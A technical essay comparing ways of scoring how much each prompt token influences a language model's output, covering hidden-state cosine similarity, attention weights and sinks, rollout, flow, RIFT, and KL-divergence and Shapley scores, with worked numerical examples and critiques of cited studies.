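*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) compared the hidden states of the same tokens before and after changes to the input. The average cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99 for BERT and RoBERTa models trained one way, but one of the same changes reduced it to between 0.66 and 0.75 for models trained another way. We therefore need to know what is normal for a model before we can call a cosine of 0.94 high or low.

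These are older and smaller encoders, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current models. There is evidence of a similar tendency in newer decoders, but from a different measure. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gave Gemma 7B increasingly long addition problems and measured how far the last-layer states lay from their mean. The states were considerably more spread out when the prompt began with the usual start-of-text marker than when it didn't.

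The paper's explanation is that attention repeatedly mixes information from different positions, which pulls the states together. The start marker's value vector is very short, so a head that directs most of its attention there adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. Leaving out the marker may therefore change the cosines throughout the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how narrow the cone is in Gemma, because the distance from the mean also depends on the lengths of the states.

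Crowding can also result from a few unusually large dimensions. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 60 in both states, while the others are unrelated and have a typical size of 0.5. The large entry contributes 3,600 to the squared length, and the others together contribute about 1,024. The cosine is then about 3,600/4,624, or 0.78, although the states agree in just one dimension. If the large entry is instead 10 in one of the states, the cosine drops to about 0.26. This change might have little effect on the output, because the learned factors in the model's normalisation can shrink a large dimension before the next computation. The cosine doesn't include those factors unless the analyst applies them first.

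### Ignoring length

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which may contain useful information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) examined whether changes in hidden states, from token to token and from layer to layer, are associated with correct answers. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, a score based on straight-line distance did much better than cosine versions, and the cosine between successive times often did worse than chance. The researchers conclude that the signal comes mainly from the size of the changes.

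On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model that Ardoin and colleagues used, the cosine versions could match or beat the distance-based score. This mildly supports their choice of cosine similarity, but the study was about whether whole answers are correct, and a token's influence on an answer may depend on other features of the hidden states.

### Subtracting the mean

The usual correction for crowding is to subtract the average state m from both vectors before calculating the cosine:

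centred cosine = cos(h_i − m, h_j − m)

The three states (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have pairwise cosines above 0.97. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), makes the differences between them much clearer. The first two states then have a cosine of 0 with each other, and each has a cosine of −0.71 with the third.

The result depends on which states go into the mean. If the analyst averages over the prompt, the centred states add up to zero. For eight centred states of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is then −1/7, so some tokens will look dissimilar whatever the prompt is about. Averaging over many other texts avoids this constraint, but the scores then depend on the choice of texts.

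Subtracting the mean hidden state can also remove what the analyst is looking for. If a prompt is entirely about Italy, most of its hidden states probably contain a component for Italy, and so does their mean. Subtracting the mean weakens that component in those states, even though it may be the main reason the model answers "Rome".

Subtraction also does not solve the problem of a large dimension whose value varies between tokens. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation would reduce the large dimension's influence, but it would also magnify dimensions that contain mostly noise.

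Centring also weakens the argument in *Finding the Evidence*, because a cosine of 1 no longer guarantees equal predictions. For example, with the same mean of (10, 0, 0), the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 0) have a centred cosine of exactly 1, but their original directions differ, so the model can give different outputs for them.

Xiao and colleagues handle the narrow range more simply, by rescaling the cosines within each solution so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged, including any errors in it. It can be misleading when used to colour a prompt, since tokens with cosines of 0.970 and 0.975 could get the lightest and darkest colours.

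### Baseten's forehead example

O'Neill, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes and hosts AI models, criticize cosine similarity as "cosplay" in *Attention-based attribution*. In their example, a model reads the transcript of a medical consultation and writes a note that lists three injuries, including a bruise on the forehead. The relevant line in the transcript is "It's a bump with a small cut", which follows the question "And the forehead injury?" Attention coefficients from layer 40 of Qwen2.5-32B find this line, but the cosine method misses it.

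The cosine method in this example splits the transcript into short chunks and passes each one separately to an embedding model. The vector for the line about the bump can't include "forehead" because the embedding model never receives the question before it. A hidden state from the model that wrote the note could include that information, since the question comes earlier in the same text. The method fails here because it embeds the chunks separately, and the example doesn't test cosine similarity between hidden states.

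O'Neill and colleagues rightly criticise vendors who have access only to a closed model's output text and calculate similarity from it. That similarity shows nothing about how the model produced the text.

Their evidence for the alternative is thin, though, and Baseten sells attention-based attribution as part of its training platform. The example is synthetic, and the researchers call it simple and contrived. Doctors helped them choose the layers for the product by comparing results blind and picking those that best matched their intuition. This favours scores that look plausible to a reader. The post includes no test of whether removing the line about the bump also removes the forehead injury from the note.

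In the same post, O'Neill and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect statements that the input didn't support. Classifiers that used hidden states worked better than those that used attention. Hidden states can evidently contain relevant information that a single cosine doesn't capture.

A fairer comparison would take both scores from the same model and text. Ding and colleagues did roughly this, using hidden states and attention coefficients from adjacent layers, and found their basic attention method about as accurate as the averaged cosine similarity. They measured accuracy against sources that people had marked, and separately assessed how faithful their own methods were to the model that wrote the answer.

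## Weights as scores

Researchers get the weights for token scores in three ways, and each way answers a different question about a token.

### Where the weights come from

The weights that Ardoin and colleagues' network learned describe the patch vector, and Llama doesn't use them when it processes the prompt normally.

Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. Each attention head converts the hidden state at position i into a "query" vector q_i, and the state at every position j up to i into a "key" vector k_j. The weight on position j is

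α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key vector. Positions whose keys match the query get large weights. Training adjusts them only to improve the model's predictions, so there is no guarantee that they explain anything.

A token also has a separate weight for each attention head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so in "What is the capital of this country?" the final position has 1,024 weights on "capital". To colour the word, an analyst has to pick one head or combine them all, usually by averaging.

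Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use training data to decide how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, has one coefficient θ for each head and scores a token as

score of token j = Σ θ_h × (attention of head h to token j)

The sum covers all heads in all layers, and each head's attention is averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head gives "capital" a weight of 0.3 and "What" 0.05, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain averages are 0.2 and 0.425, so "What" ranks first. If training has set the two heads' coefficients to 2 and 0, "capital" ranks first instead, with a score of 0.6 against 0.1 for "What".

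To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers. For each prompt, they hid a random half of the tokens from the model and measured the probability of the original answer, repeating this 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens followed the measured probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but they only have to do it once per model. After that, AT2 can score a new prompt without hiding any tokens.

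### A coefficient is not a contribution

A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 adds a piece of length 0.8 to the sum. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a piece of length 2. The second vector contributes more than twice as much, although its weight is eight times smaller. The corrected score is therefore the length of the weighted vector:

‖w_i h_i‖ = |w_i| × ‖h_i‖

The correction can matter a great deal for hidden states. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's state in GPT-2 Medium grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer, far longer than the states at other positions. With a weight of 0.1, a state of length 3,600 would contribute 360 to a patch vector, while a state of length 500 with a weight of 0.5 would contribute 250. A display of the weights alone would give the darker colour to the token that contributes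 less.

Contributions can also cancel. Suppose three tokens contribute (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which is the third token's contribution, but the corrected scores are 4, 4 and 1. Measuring how far each contribution points in the direction of the sum instead gives 0, 0 and 1. But the first token's score of 0 is also misleading, because removing that token alone would change the sum to (−4, 1). A single number per token cannot show both that two contributions are large and that they cancel.

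Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, worked out the length correction for attention. A head adds up not the hidden states x_j but linearly transformed versions of them, f(x_j), so the corrected score of position j is

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖

In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of f(x), whereas the attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT evidently reduces the contribution of common words such as "the" by shortening their vectors, which the attention weights don't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected scores also matched words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

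This correction still covers only one attention step, so it leaves out both the earlier mixing of words and everything that later layers do.

### Splitting the final state by token

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, follow each token's share through all the layers. At the start, the vector at each position comes entirely from its own token. They then split every later state into one part per prompt token, plus a remainder for constants that the model adds along the way:

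h_final = part from token 1 + … + part from token T + remainder

Attention's output is easy to split into parts if one treats the attention weights as given, because a weighted sum of vectors is also a weighted sum of their parts. Normalisation divides a state by a number that depends on the whole state, so Oh and Schuler divide every part by that same number. The feed-forward update includes a curved activation function, which they replace with its tangent line at the value that occurred. The line's slope multiplies each part, and its constant term goes into the remainder. Since the tangent touches the curve at that value, the parts add up exactly to the model's final state.

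The model's output matrix then converts each part into its share of the raw next-token scores. To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its share and record how far the log-probability of the next token falls. Suppose the next token can only be "Rome" or "Milan", the raw score of "Rome" is 2 higher, and "Italy" contributes 3 to that difference. The probability of "Rome" is 0.88 with that contribution and 0.27 without it, so its log-probability falls by 1.7 bits. Unlike a vector's length, this measure accounts for direction and for cancellation between parts. It needs only one run of the model, and one can add up the drops over several answer tokens.

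The parts add up exactly, but subtracting a token's part is not the same as removing the token. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one token contributes 3 to the input and another contributes −5, the total is −2 and the output is zero. The tangent is flat there, so both tokens get a part of zero, even though the unit would output 3 without the second token.

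The same happens with attention. In an instruction to return the first of two values, the word "first" may matter mainly because it changes which value the later heads attend to. The decomposition keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the full prompt, so it misses this influence.

Oh and Schuler compared their measure with attention weights on OPT, a model with about 125 million parameters, using newswire and other English text. The correlation was weak in every layer and highest in the first, where the states haven't yet mixed. The strongest predictor of a word's importance was how often it occurs together with the next word, as "medical" does with "hospital".

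Whether such a decomposition picks out useful words is a separate matter. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, scored the tokens of prompts with small BERT models, kept only the highest-scoring ones and gave the shortened prompts to larger models. They used two scores: GlobEnc, which combines length-corrected contributions over the layers, and DecompX, which decomposes the states in much the same way as Oh and Schuler. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, in per cent, when it received half of the tokens:

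| Tokens kept | Film reviews | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 96 |
| Top half by GlobEnc | 93 | 33 |
| Top half by DecompX | 64 | 53 |
| Random half | 89 | 1–6 |
| Bottom half by GlobEnc | 63 | 1 |
| Bottom half by DecompX | 70 | 1 |

On the film reviews, the half that DecompX ranked highest was less useful than both a random half and the half it ranked lowest. DecompX did best on the maths problems, so the more complete decomposition isn't reliably the better guide. The test is also indirect, because the scores reflect how BERT processed the text, and o3-mini may process it differently.

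### Attention and the output

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights in text classifiers agreed only modestly with the effect of leaving out each word, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3 on film reviews. It also found that very different weights could give the same prediction. In one negative review, the emphasis could move from "waste" to "was". Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion by altering the weights, according to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests to decide when it can serve as one. Most of the dispute concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, in which every state mixes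 information from neighbouring words. In Jain and Wallace's simpler models, where each state contained one word, the correlation with gradient-based scores on film reviews was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent models. Mixing was probably a large part of the reason for the weak agreement, and a current model mixes its states in dozens of layers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results with AT2 suggest that attention contains useful information about a prompt's influence, but that the plain average can obscure it. They removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measured how much less likely the answer became. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of questions and news summaries, as well as a reasoning model, whose intermediate thoughts they scored.

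AT2 consistently did better than both averaged attention and a gradient method. Averaged attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed nearly as well as a method that needs much more computation because it repeatedly removes tokens from every new prompt. It also worked about as well when trained on prompts from a general collection as on prompts from the task itself. In an example about an American football match, averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted words about the relevant field goals.

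Removal tests can mislead if they use the scores to decide how many tokens to keep. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in such tests, a method with higher average scores leaves more of the prompt intact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by removing a fixed number of tokens in one test and comparing rankings in the other.

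But AT2 is trained on the same kind of removal used to test it, and it assumes that the effects of tokens add up. Suppose an experimenter hides each of two phrases at random half of the time. If either phrase is enough for the answer, the answer is certain when the first phrase is present and has an average probability of 0.5 when it isn't, so the phrase's score is the difference, 0.5. If the answer requires both phrases, the averages are 0.5 and 0, and the score is again 0.5. Random removal gives repeated phrases a positive score, which removing one phrase at a time would not, but the scores don't show whether either phrase is enough or both are needed.

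### Attention sinks

The average works badly partly because many heads direct most of their attention to a token that has little to do with the answer, called an attention sink. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink as the token that receives the highest attention weight from the others. It is usually the first token, but it can be anywhere. Its strength also varies between heads. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one.

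The usual explanation begins with the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to one even if the prompt contains nothing useful for that head. The head then puts the spare weight on sink tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls the result a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, because the vectors that heads collect from sink tokens tend to be short. Researchers have confirmed this in several model families, including BERT, LLaMA and OLMo. How training makes the vectors short remains unclear.

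*One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives a simple bound. If v_j is the vector that a head collects from position j, then

‖Σ α_j v_j‖ ≤ Σ α_j ‖v_j‖

Suppose a sink gets 90% of the attention and its vector has length 0.1, while the other tokens share the remaining 10% and their vectors have length 10. The sink then contributes 0.09 and the other tokens together contribute up to 1. Colouring the tokens by attention weight would make the sink look nine times as important as all the other tokens combined.

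Kobayashi and colleagues had found this pattern in BERT. Separator tokens, full stops and commas received large weights, but their length-corrected contributions were generally small. For the separators, the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token is a natural sink in a decoder. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. If it is a fixed start marker, its state is therefore the same in every prompt.

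*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis according to which sinks contain global information that affects the output. This could be true of sinks that come later in the text or image, but not of a start marker at the beginning of a decoder's input, which can't contain anything about the particular prompt.

The two length corrections can move a sink's score in opposite directions. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token has an unusually long hidden state, so the correction for a patch vector, ‖w_i h_i‖, would raise its score. The correction for attention would normally lower the score, because the vector that heads read from a sink is short.

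A test that removes a sink may find a large effect even though the sink itself contributes little. If an experimenter hides the sink in the example, the softmax redistributes its 90% of the weight among the other tokens. Their weights grow tenfold, and the head adds a large vector where it used to add almost nothing.

### Adding up all the routes

An attention weight in a late layer refers to a hidden state, not to a word of the prompt. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the words. Both treat the model as a network with one node for each position after each layer. Links run from every node to the same and later positions in the next layer. To calculate the strength of a link, they average the attention over all heads and mix it equally with the residual connection, through which a state passes to the next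 layer unchanged:

c(i, j) = ½ × (average attention from i to j), plus ½ if i = j

In a two-layer example with the tokens "Italy" and "is", in that order, "is" gives "Italy" an attention weight of 0.4 and itself 0.6 in both layers, while "Italy" can only attend to itself. The link from "Italy" to "is" then has a strength of 0.2, the link from "is" to itself 0.8, and the link from "Italy" to itself 1. Two routes lead from the word "Italy" to the final state at "is", because the move from one token to the other can happen in either layer.

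Attention rollout multiplies the strengths along each route and adds the products. The route that jumps in the first layer gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the route that jumps in the second gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the score of "Italy" is 0.36. In practice, implementations multiply the matrices of all the layers, which gives the same result.

Attention flow treats the strengths as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most water that could pass from the word to the final state. Here, the two routes share no pipe and each can carry 0.2, so the score is 0.4.

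Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer encoder that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct form. The Spearman correlation with this change was 0.29 for the last layer's attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, all three correlations were around 0.1.

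Both methods use only attention weights, leaving out the lengths and directions of the vectors and the feed-forward updates. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes "influence" in this context as what the rollout calculation passes on, not how the hidden states actually develop.

Abnar and Zuidema also warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. Researchers have still used rollout on decoders, with mixed results. *AtMan* (2023) tested how well different methods find the relevant text in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rollout reached an average precision of 23%, compared with 74% for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) used a masking test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to compare rollout and two simpler attention scores with a method that traces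 the correct answer's output vector back to the input. The tracing method did better on all three datasets.

### Why early tokens have more routes

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, explain the bias by counting. A route through a decoder can stay at a position or move to a later one in each layer, but it can't go back. For a word s positions before the answer position and a model with L layers, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient

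N = C(s + L − 1, L − 1)

A model with 28 layers has 28 routes from the previous token, one for each layer in which the jump can happen. It has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes from a token 100 positions back, because a route can pass through any of the positions in between.

If every link has the same strength c, the product along each route of L links is c^L, and rollout adds these over all N routes to give c^L × N. The score grows enormously with distance because N does, although no token has a stronger connection than any other.

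Flow grows more slowly but in the same direction. From a word s positions back, s + 1 links lead to positions from which the answer is still reachable, so the flow can't exceed c(s + 1). It can reach that limit because one portion can jump to each of the s + 1 positions in the first layer, stay there, and move to the answer position in the last layer, with no two portions using the same link.

Real attention weights aren't equal, so this is only a baseline, but real models have a similar bottleneck for flow. All flow from a word must enter the answer position through the last layer, from positions at or after the word, so the last layer's attention to those positions limits the flow. The number of these positions falls from nearly all for an early word to only a few for a late one. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B model, the flow exactly equaled this limit, so the score depended only on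 the last layer's attention and the word's position.

### The strongest single route

RIFT, the method the paper is named after, uses the same network but scores a token only by its best route. It treats each link as an electrical resistor with a resistance of 1/c, finds the route with the smallest total resistance, and divides one by that total to get the score. In the example with "Italy", jumping in the first layer gives a total resistance of 1/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 6.25 and jumping in the second gives 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, so the score is 1/6. If all links are equally strong, every token gets the same score, however many routes it has.

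The calculation starts at the answer position in the last layer and works backwards, keeping the shortest route from each position to the answer. It scores a whole prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds.

Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer to a route's total, while a jump adds 10 if its attention weight is 0.2 and 100 if the weight is 0.02. The score therefore depends mostly on the largest attention weight between the answer position and the token. For the token that contained the answer, the best route contained only one jump in 94–100% of prompts.

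Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of replacing tokens. They used three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. In the artificial tasks, the prompt contained records such as "river: M" among filler text, and the model had to return the right letter. Depending on the task, it had to look up one key, follow a chain of two keys, or return the first of two conflicting values. The remaining prompts were SQuAD questions with one-word answers.

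In each prompt they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind, for instance one key word with another. A token's measured influence is the average size of the change in the model's preference for the right answer. They had first explored the methods on other prompts, where their original idea, a score based on all routes, failed. They then settled the design of the comparison before running it on 576 new prompts.

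The averages below are Spearman correlations with the measured influence. "Closeness" scores a token simply by how near it is to the answer position.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Chain of two keys | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

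Across the nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation was between 0.52 and 0.68, while the correlations for rollout, flow and closeness never exceeded 0.37. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, so it was no more informative than numbering them in order. Rollout also followed token position closely, though not perfectly.

The measurements were noisy. The effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59–0.71, which limits how well any score could predict them. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement at 0.48–0.63, or 77–96% of that agreement.

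Other studies have reported better results for rollout. Jin and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.5 from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a method that combines attention with gradients and KL divergence. The difference may come from where the important words appear in the prompt. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, importance was almost unrelated to position, so a score that favours early tokens couldn't benefit from that bias. In an ordinary prompt that begins with the main instruction, such a score might seem more accurate than it is.

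Much of RIFT's success comes from separating the relevant record from everything else. In the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the relevant tokens would have reached a correlation of 0.65–0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, whose effects were small, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19–0.33. On SQuAD, however, RIFT reached 0.68 and 0.67 for the two models, compared with about 0.6 for marking the answer and the nearby words from the question.

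Simpler scores also perform closer to RIFT than they appear to in the table. The largest attention weight from the answer position to a token, taken over all layers, scored between 0.03 and 0.20 below RIFT. Scoring a route by its weakest link alone did about as well as RIFT in four of the nine datasets. So the main gain comes from ignoring the many weak routes, and the electrical analogy matters less. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that a single route works so well because the model copies answers through a few specialised heads.

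Correcting for vector length, which matters so much for sinks, didn't help here. When Jin and colleagues built the links from length-corrected contributions, the correlations stayed about the same on the artificial tasks and fell slightly on SQuAD, to 0.57 and 0.65. This may be because they didn't score the tokens that usually act as sinks.

In all these tasks the answer is a single token that the model can copy from the prompt, which is probably the most favourable case for a method based on one strong jump. A summary, a translation or a judgement of tone may depend on many words at once. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the models at most 4 billion parameters. On SQuAD, Jin and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly. They also didn't test versions of rollout and flow that correct for position, although Abnar and Zuidema had recommended such a correction for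 decoders.

The 12 tokens came from the records, the filler text and the Wikipedia paragraphs. The results therefore do not show how well RIFT would score the words of an instruction or the final question mark, to which Ardoin and colleagues' network often gave a large weight.

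## KL divergence between output distributions

Jin and colleagues tested attention-based scores by replacing tokens and measuring how the output changed. One can also use that change, expressed as a KL divergence, as the token's score, without using attention weights. The score's meaning depends on how the two runs of the model differ.

### What changes between the two runs

| Design | Reference run | Second run | KL divergence for an influential token |
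|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Full prompt | Prompt without the token | High |
| Masking or replacement | Full prompt | Prompt with a filler or another word in the token's place | High |
| Averaging | Full prompt | Average over many plausible substitutes | High |
| Injection | Patch vector or full prompt | The token's hidden state alone | Low |

Deletion, replacement and averaging test whether a token is necessary when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Injection, which Ardoin and colleagues used, tests whether a hidden state is sufficient.

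The result depends on whether the experimenter changes the text or the hidden states. Erasing the state at "capital" after layer 12 is a weaker test than deleting the word, since later positions may already contain information from it. Injection has a similar problem, because the state at "Italy" in "the capital of Italy" may contain information about "capital". To test "Italy" by itself, the experimenter would have to take its state from a text containing only that word.

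An injection score also needs a baseline. Suppose the reference run gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9, and a run with only an empty placeholder gives it 0.05. If we treat all other answers as one outcome, the divergence between these runs is 2.38 nats. Injecting a state that scores 1.76 nats reduces this divergence by about a quarter, while injecting one that scores 0.04 reduces it by 98%. If the placeholder alone had scored 1.76, the first state would have contributed nothing.

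### Either token, or both

Removal and injection can give opposite results for the same token. Suppose a model answers "Rome" with probability 0.9 when it has enough information and 0.1 when it doesn't. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76 nats.

In "Name the Italian capital, the capital of Italy", either "Italian" or "Italy" identifies the country. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so both tokens have a removal score of zero, the lowest possible. Inserting either one alone into the rest of the prompt also gives a probability of 0.9, so both have an injection score of zero, the best possible.

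In "Name the capital of Italy", the model needs both "capital" and "Italy". Deleting either word reduces the probability to 0.1. Inserting either word alone also gives 0.1, if its hidden state contains no information about the other word.

| | Remove one token | Inject one token | Remove both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Both tokens are necessary | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

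In each row, the removal and injection scores are the same number with opposite meanings.

### Removing tokens together

Removing both tokens at once, as in the last column of the table, may solve the problem of repeated information. Subtracting the two separate removal scores from the joint score gives 1.76 − 0 − 0 = 1.76 when either token is enough, and 1.76 − 1.76 − 1.76 = −1.76 when both are necessary. A positive difference indicates that the tokens can substitute for each other, and a negative one that they work together.

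Testing every pair of tokens in a 100-token prompt takes 4,950 runs, one for each pair. This still misses information that occurs three times, because one copy always remains. Testing every possible combination of tokens would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. An analyst who already suspects that two phrases repeat each other can test just those two.

Shapley averaging, which comes from game theory, combines the results of many joint removals into one score per token. One starts with an empty prompt, adds the tokens one at a time in some order, and records how much closer each token brings the output to the full prompt's output. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

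When either token is enough, the one added first contributes 1.76 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.88. When both are necessary, the one added second contributes the full 1.76, so the average is again 0.88. Shapley averaging prevents repeated tokens from scoring zero, but it doesn't distinguish repeated tokens from tokens that are only effective together. The random removals used for AT2 had the same limitation.

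Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical methods have to approximate this calculation. Sampling 100 random token orders for a 100-token prompt still takes about 10,000 runs, compared with 101 for deleting each token once. Many of the intermediate prompts are also disconnected fragments such as "the of Italy", and the model's output on them may have little to do with how it processes the full sentence.

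### From one next token to a whole continuation

For a single next token, the analyst can calculate the KL divergence exactly by adding up one term per vocabulary entry. For a whole continuation, the sum would include every possible text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, estimate it from samples. The model writes n continuations d₁ to d_n of the full prompt p. The researchers then calculate how probable the same continuations are after the prompt without token i:

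score of token i ≈ (1/n) Σ [ln P(d_k | p) − ln P(d_k | p without i)]

Suppose three continuations have log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −9 after the full prompt, and −13, −11.5 and −14 after the shortened one. The differences are 3, −0.5 and 5, so the estimated score is their mean, 2.5 nats. The second difference is negative because that continuation is more probable without the token. If a small sample contains many continuations like this, the estimate can be negative, even though the true divergence is never negative.

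More samples make the estimate more precise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 nats, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.3 nats. The same samples work for every prompt token because they are all generated from the full prompt.

The divergence also depends on the length of the continuations. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. The divergence for the whole text is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each position, and it never decreases as the text gets longer. A total of 15 nats over 30 tokens could mean half a nat at every token, or 15 nats at the first token and none afterwards. A prompt token that shapes the whole story would be more likely to produce the even spread, while one that affects only the next word would produce the concentrated one.

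### What the full stop's score measures

Melamed and colleagues studied optimized prompts, which are strings of apparently unrelated words found by an algorithm. These prompts lead a model to much the same output as an ordinary sentence. To analyse them word by word, they trained a small six-layer model with one token per word. Its training data was TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories simple enough for a three-year-old.

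For the ordinary prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the three highest deletion scores were 14.80 for the full stop, 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". If the scores are in nats, deleting the full stop made the sampled continuations less probable by a geometric average factor of about 2.7 million, compared with about 2,100 for "Tom" and 8 for "played".

Melamed and colleagues attribute the high scores of final punctuation marks to their position, because the last token can strongly influence a model that writes from left to right. But deleting the full stop also leaves the sentence unfinished. After the complete prompt, the model will usually start a new sentence, perhaps with "They". Without the full stop, the prompt ends with "in the grass", so the most likely next token is presumably the missing full stop, and "They" is very unlikely.

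If the model writes the missing full stop, the text becomes identical to the original prompt, so the model has the same probabilities for the rest of the story. If it adds the full stop 80% of the time, then 80% of the stories come from the same distribution as before but start one token later. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of the same words in the same positions, so this delay makes the divergence very large.

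The full stop certainly influences the next token. A score of 14.80 doesn't show that it influences what happens in the story.

Other results in the paper also make the score hard to interpret as a measure of content. The researchers kept an optimized prompt only if its divergence from the original was at most 10 nats. The one they found for Tom's sentence begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". By this measure, replacing the original prompt with the optimized one changes the output less than deleting the original's full stop. The optimized prompt also ends in a full stop, which scores 16.23, while no other token in it scores above 2.75.

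The researchers also scored optimized prompts for 17 other models with up to 3 billion parameters. Punctuation was the most common type of top-scoring token in base models, which continue a text, but not in the versions trained to follow instructions. Both explanations could account for this, because in a chat format marker tokens follow the full stop, so it is neither the last token nor the only sign that the text has ended.

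A few controls could help to separate the explanations:

- Replace the full stop with an exclamation mark, which also ends the sentence. A low score would suggest that the boundary matters more than the particular token.
- Delete a full stop from the middle of a two-sentence prompt. A high score there couldn't result from being the last token.
- Report the divergence at each position of the continuation. If nearly all of it occurs at the first token, the effect on the later story is small.

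Broken grammar could also have raised the score of "Tom", since deleting it leaves the sentence without a subject. But deleting "Bob" from "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." removes the subject too, and the score is only 1.07, so a missing subject alone doesn't always have a large effect. Tom's higher score may come from continuations that repeat his name, but two sentences aren't enough to tell.

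Melamed and colleagues also found that the top-scoring token in a prompt had a far larger effect than the rest, which they consider consistent with earlier work concluding that optimized prompts consist largely of "filler" tokens. Deleting one token at a time can't establish that the low-scoring tokens are filler, because two tokens with the same function would both score low. Deleting all the supposed filler at once would be a better test.

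### Averaging over plausible substitutes

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids many broken sentences by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. For a response r and a prompt p, the score of the token at position i is

A_i = ln [ P(r | p) / Σ_x B(x) P(r | p with x at position i) ]

B(x) is the probability of token x at that position, given all the other tokens in the prompt. A model that reads from left to right doesn't provide this probability directly, because it also depends on the later tokens. The researchers calculate it with Bayes' rule. For each x, they multiply its probability given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given the earlier tokens and x, then divide by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

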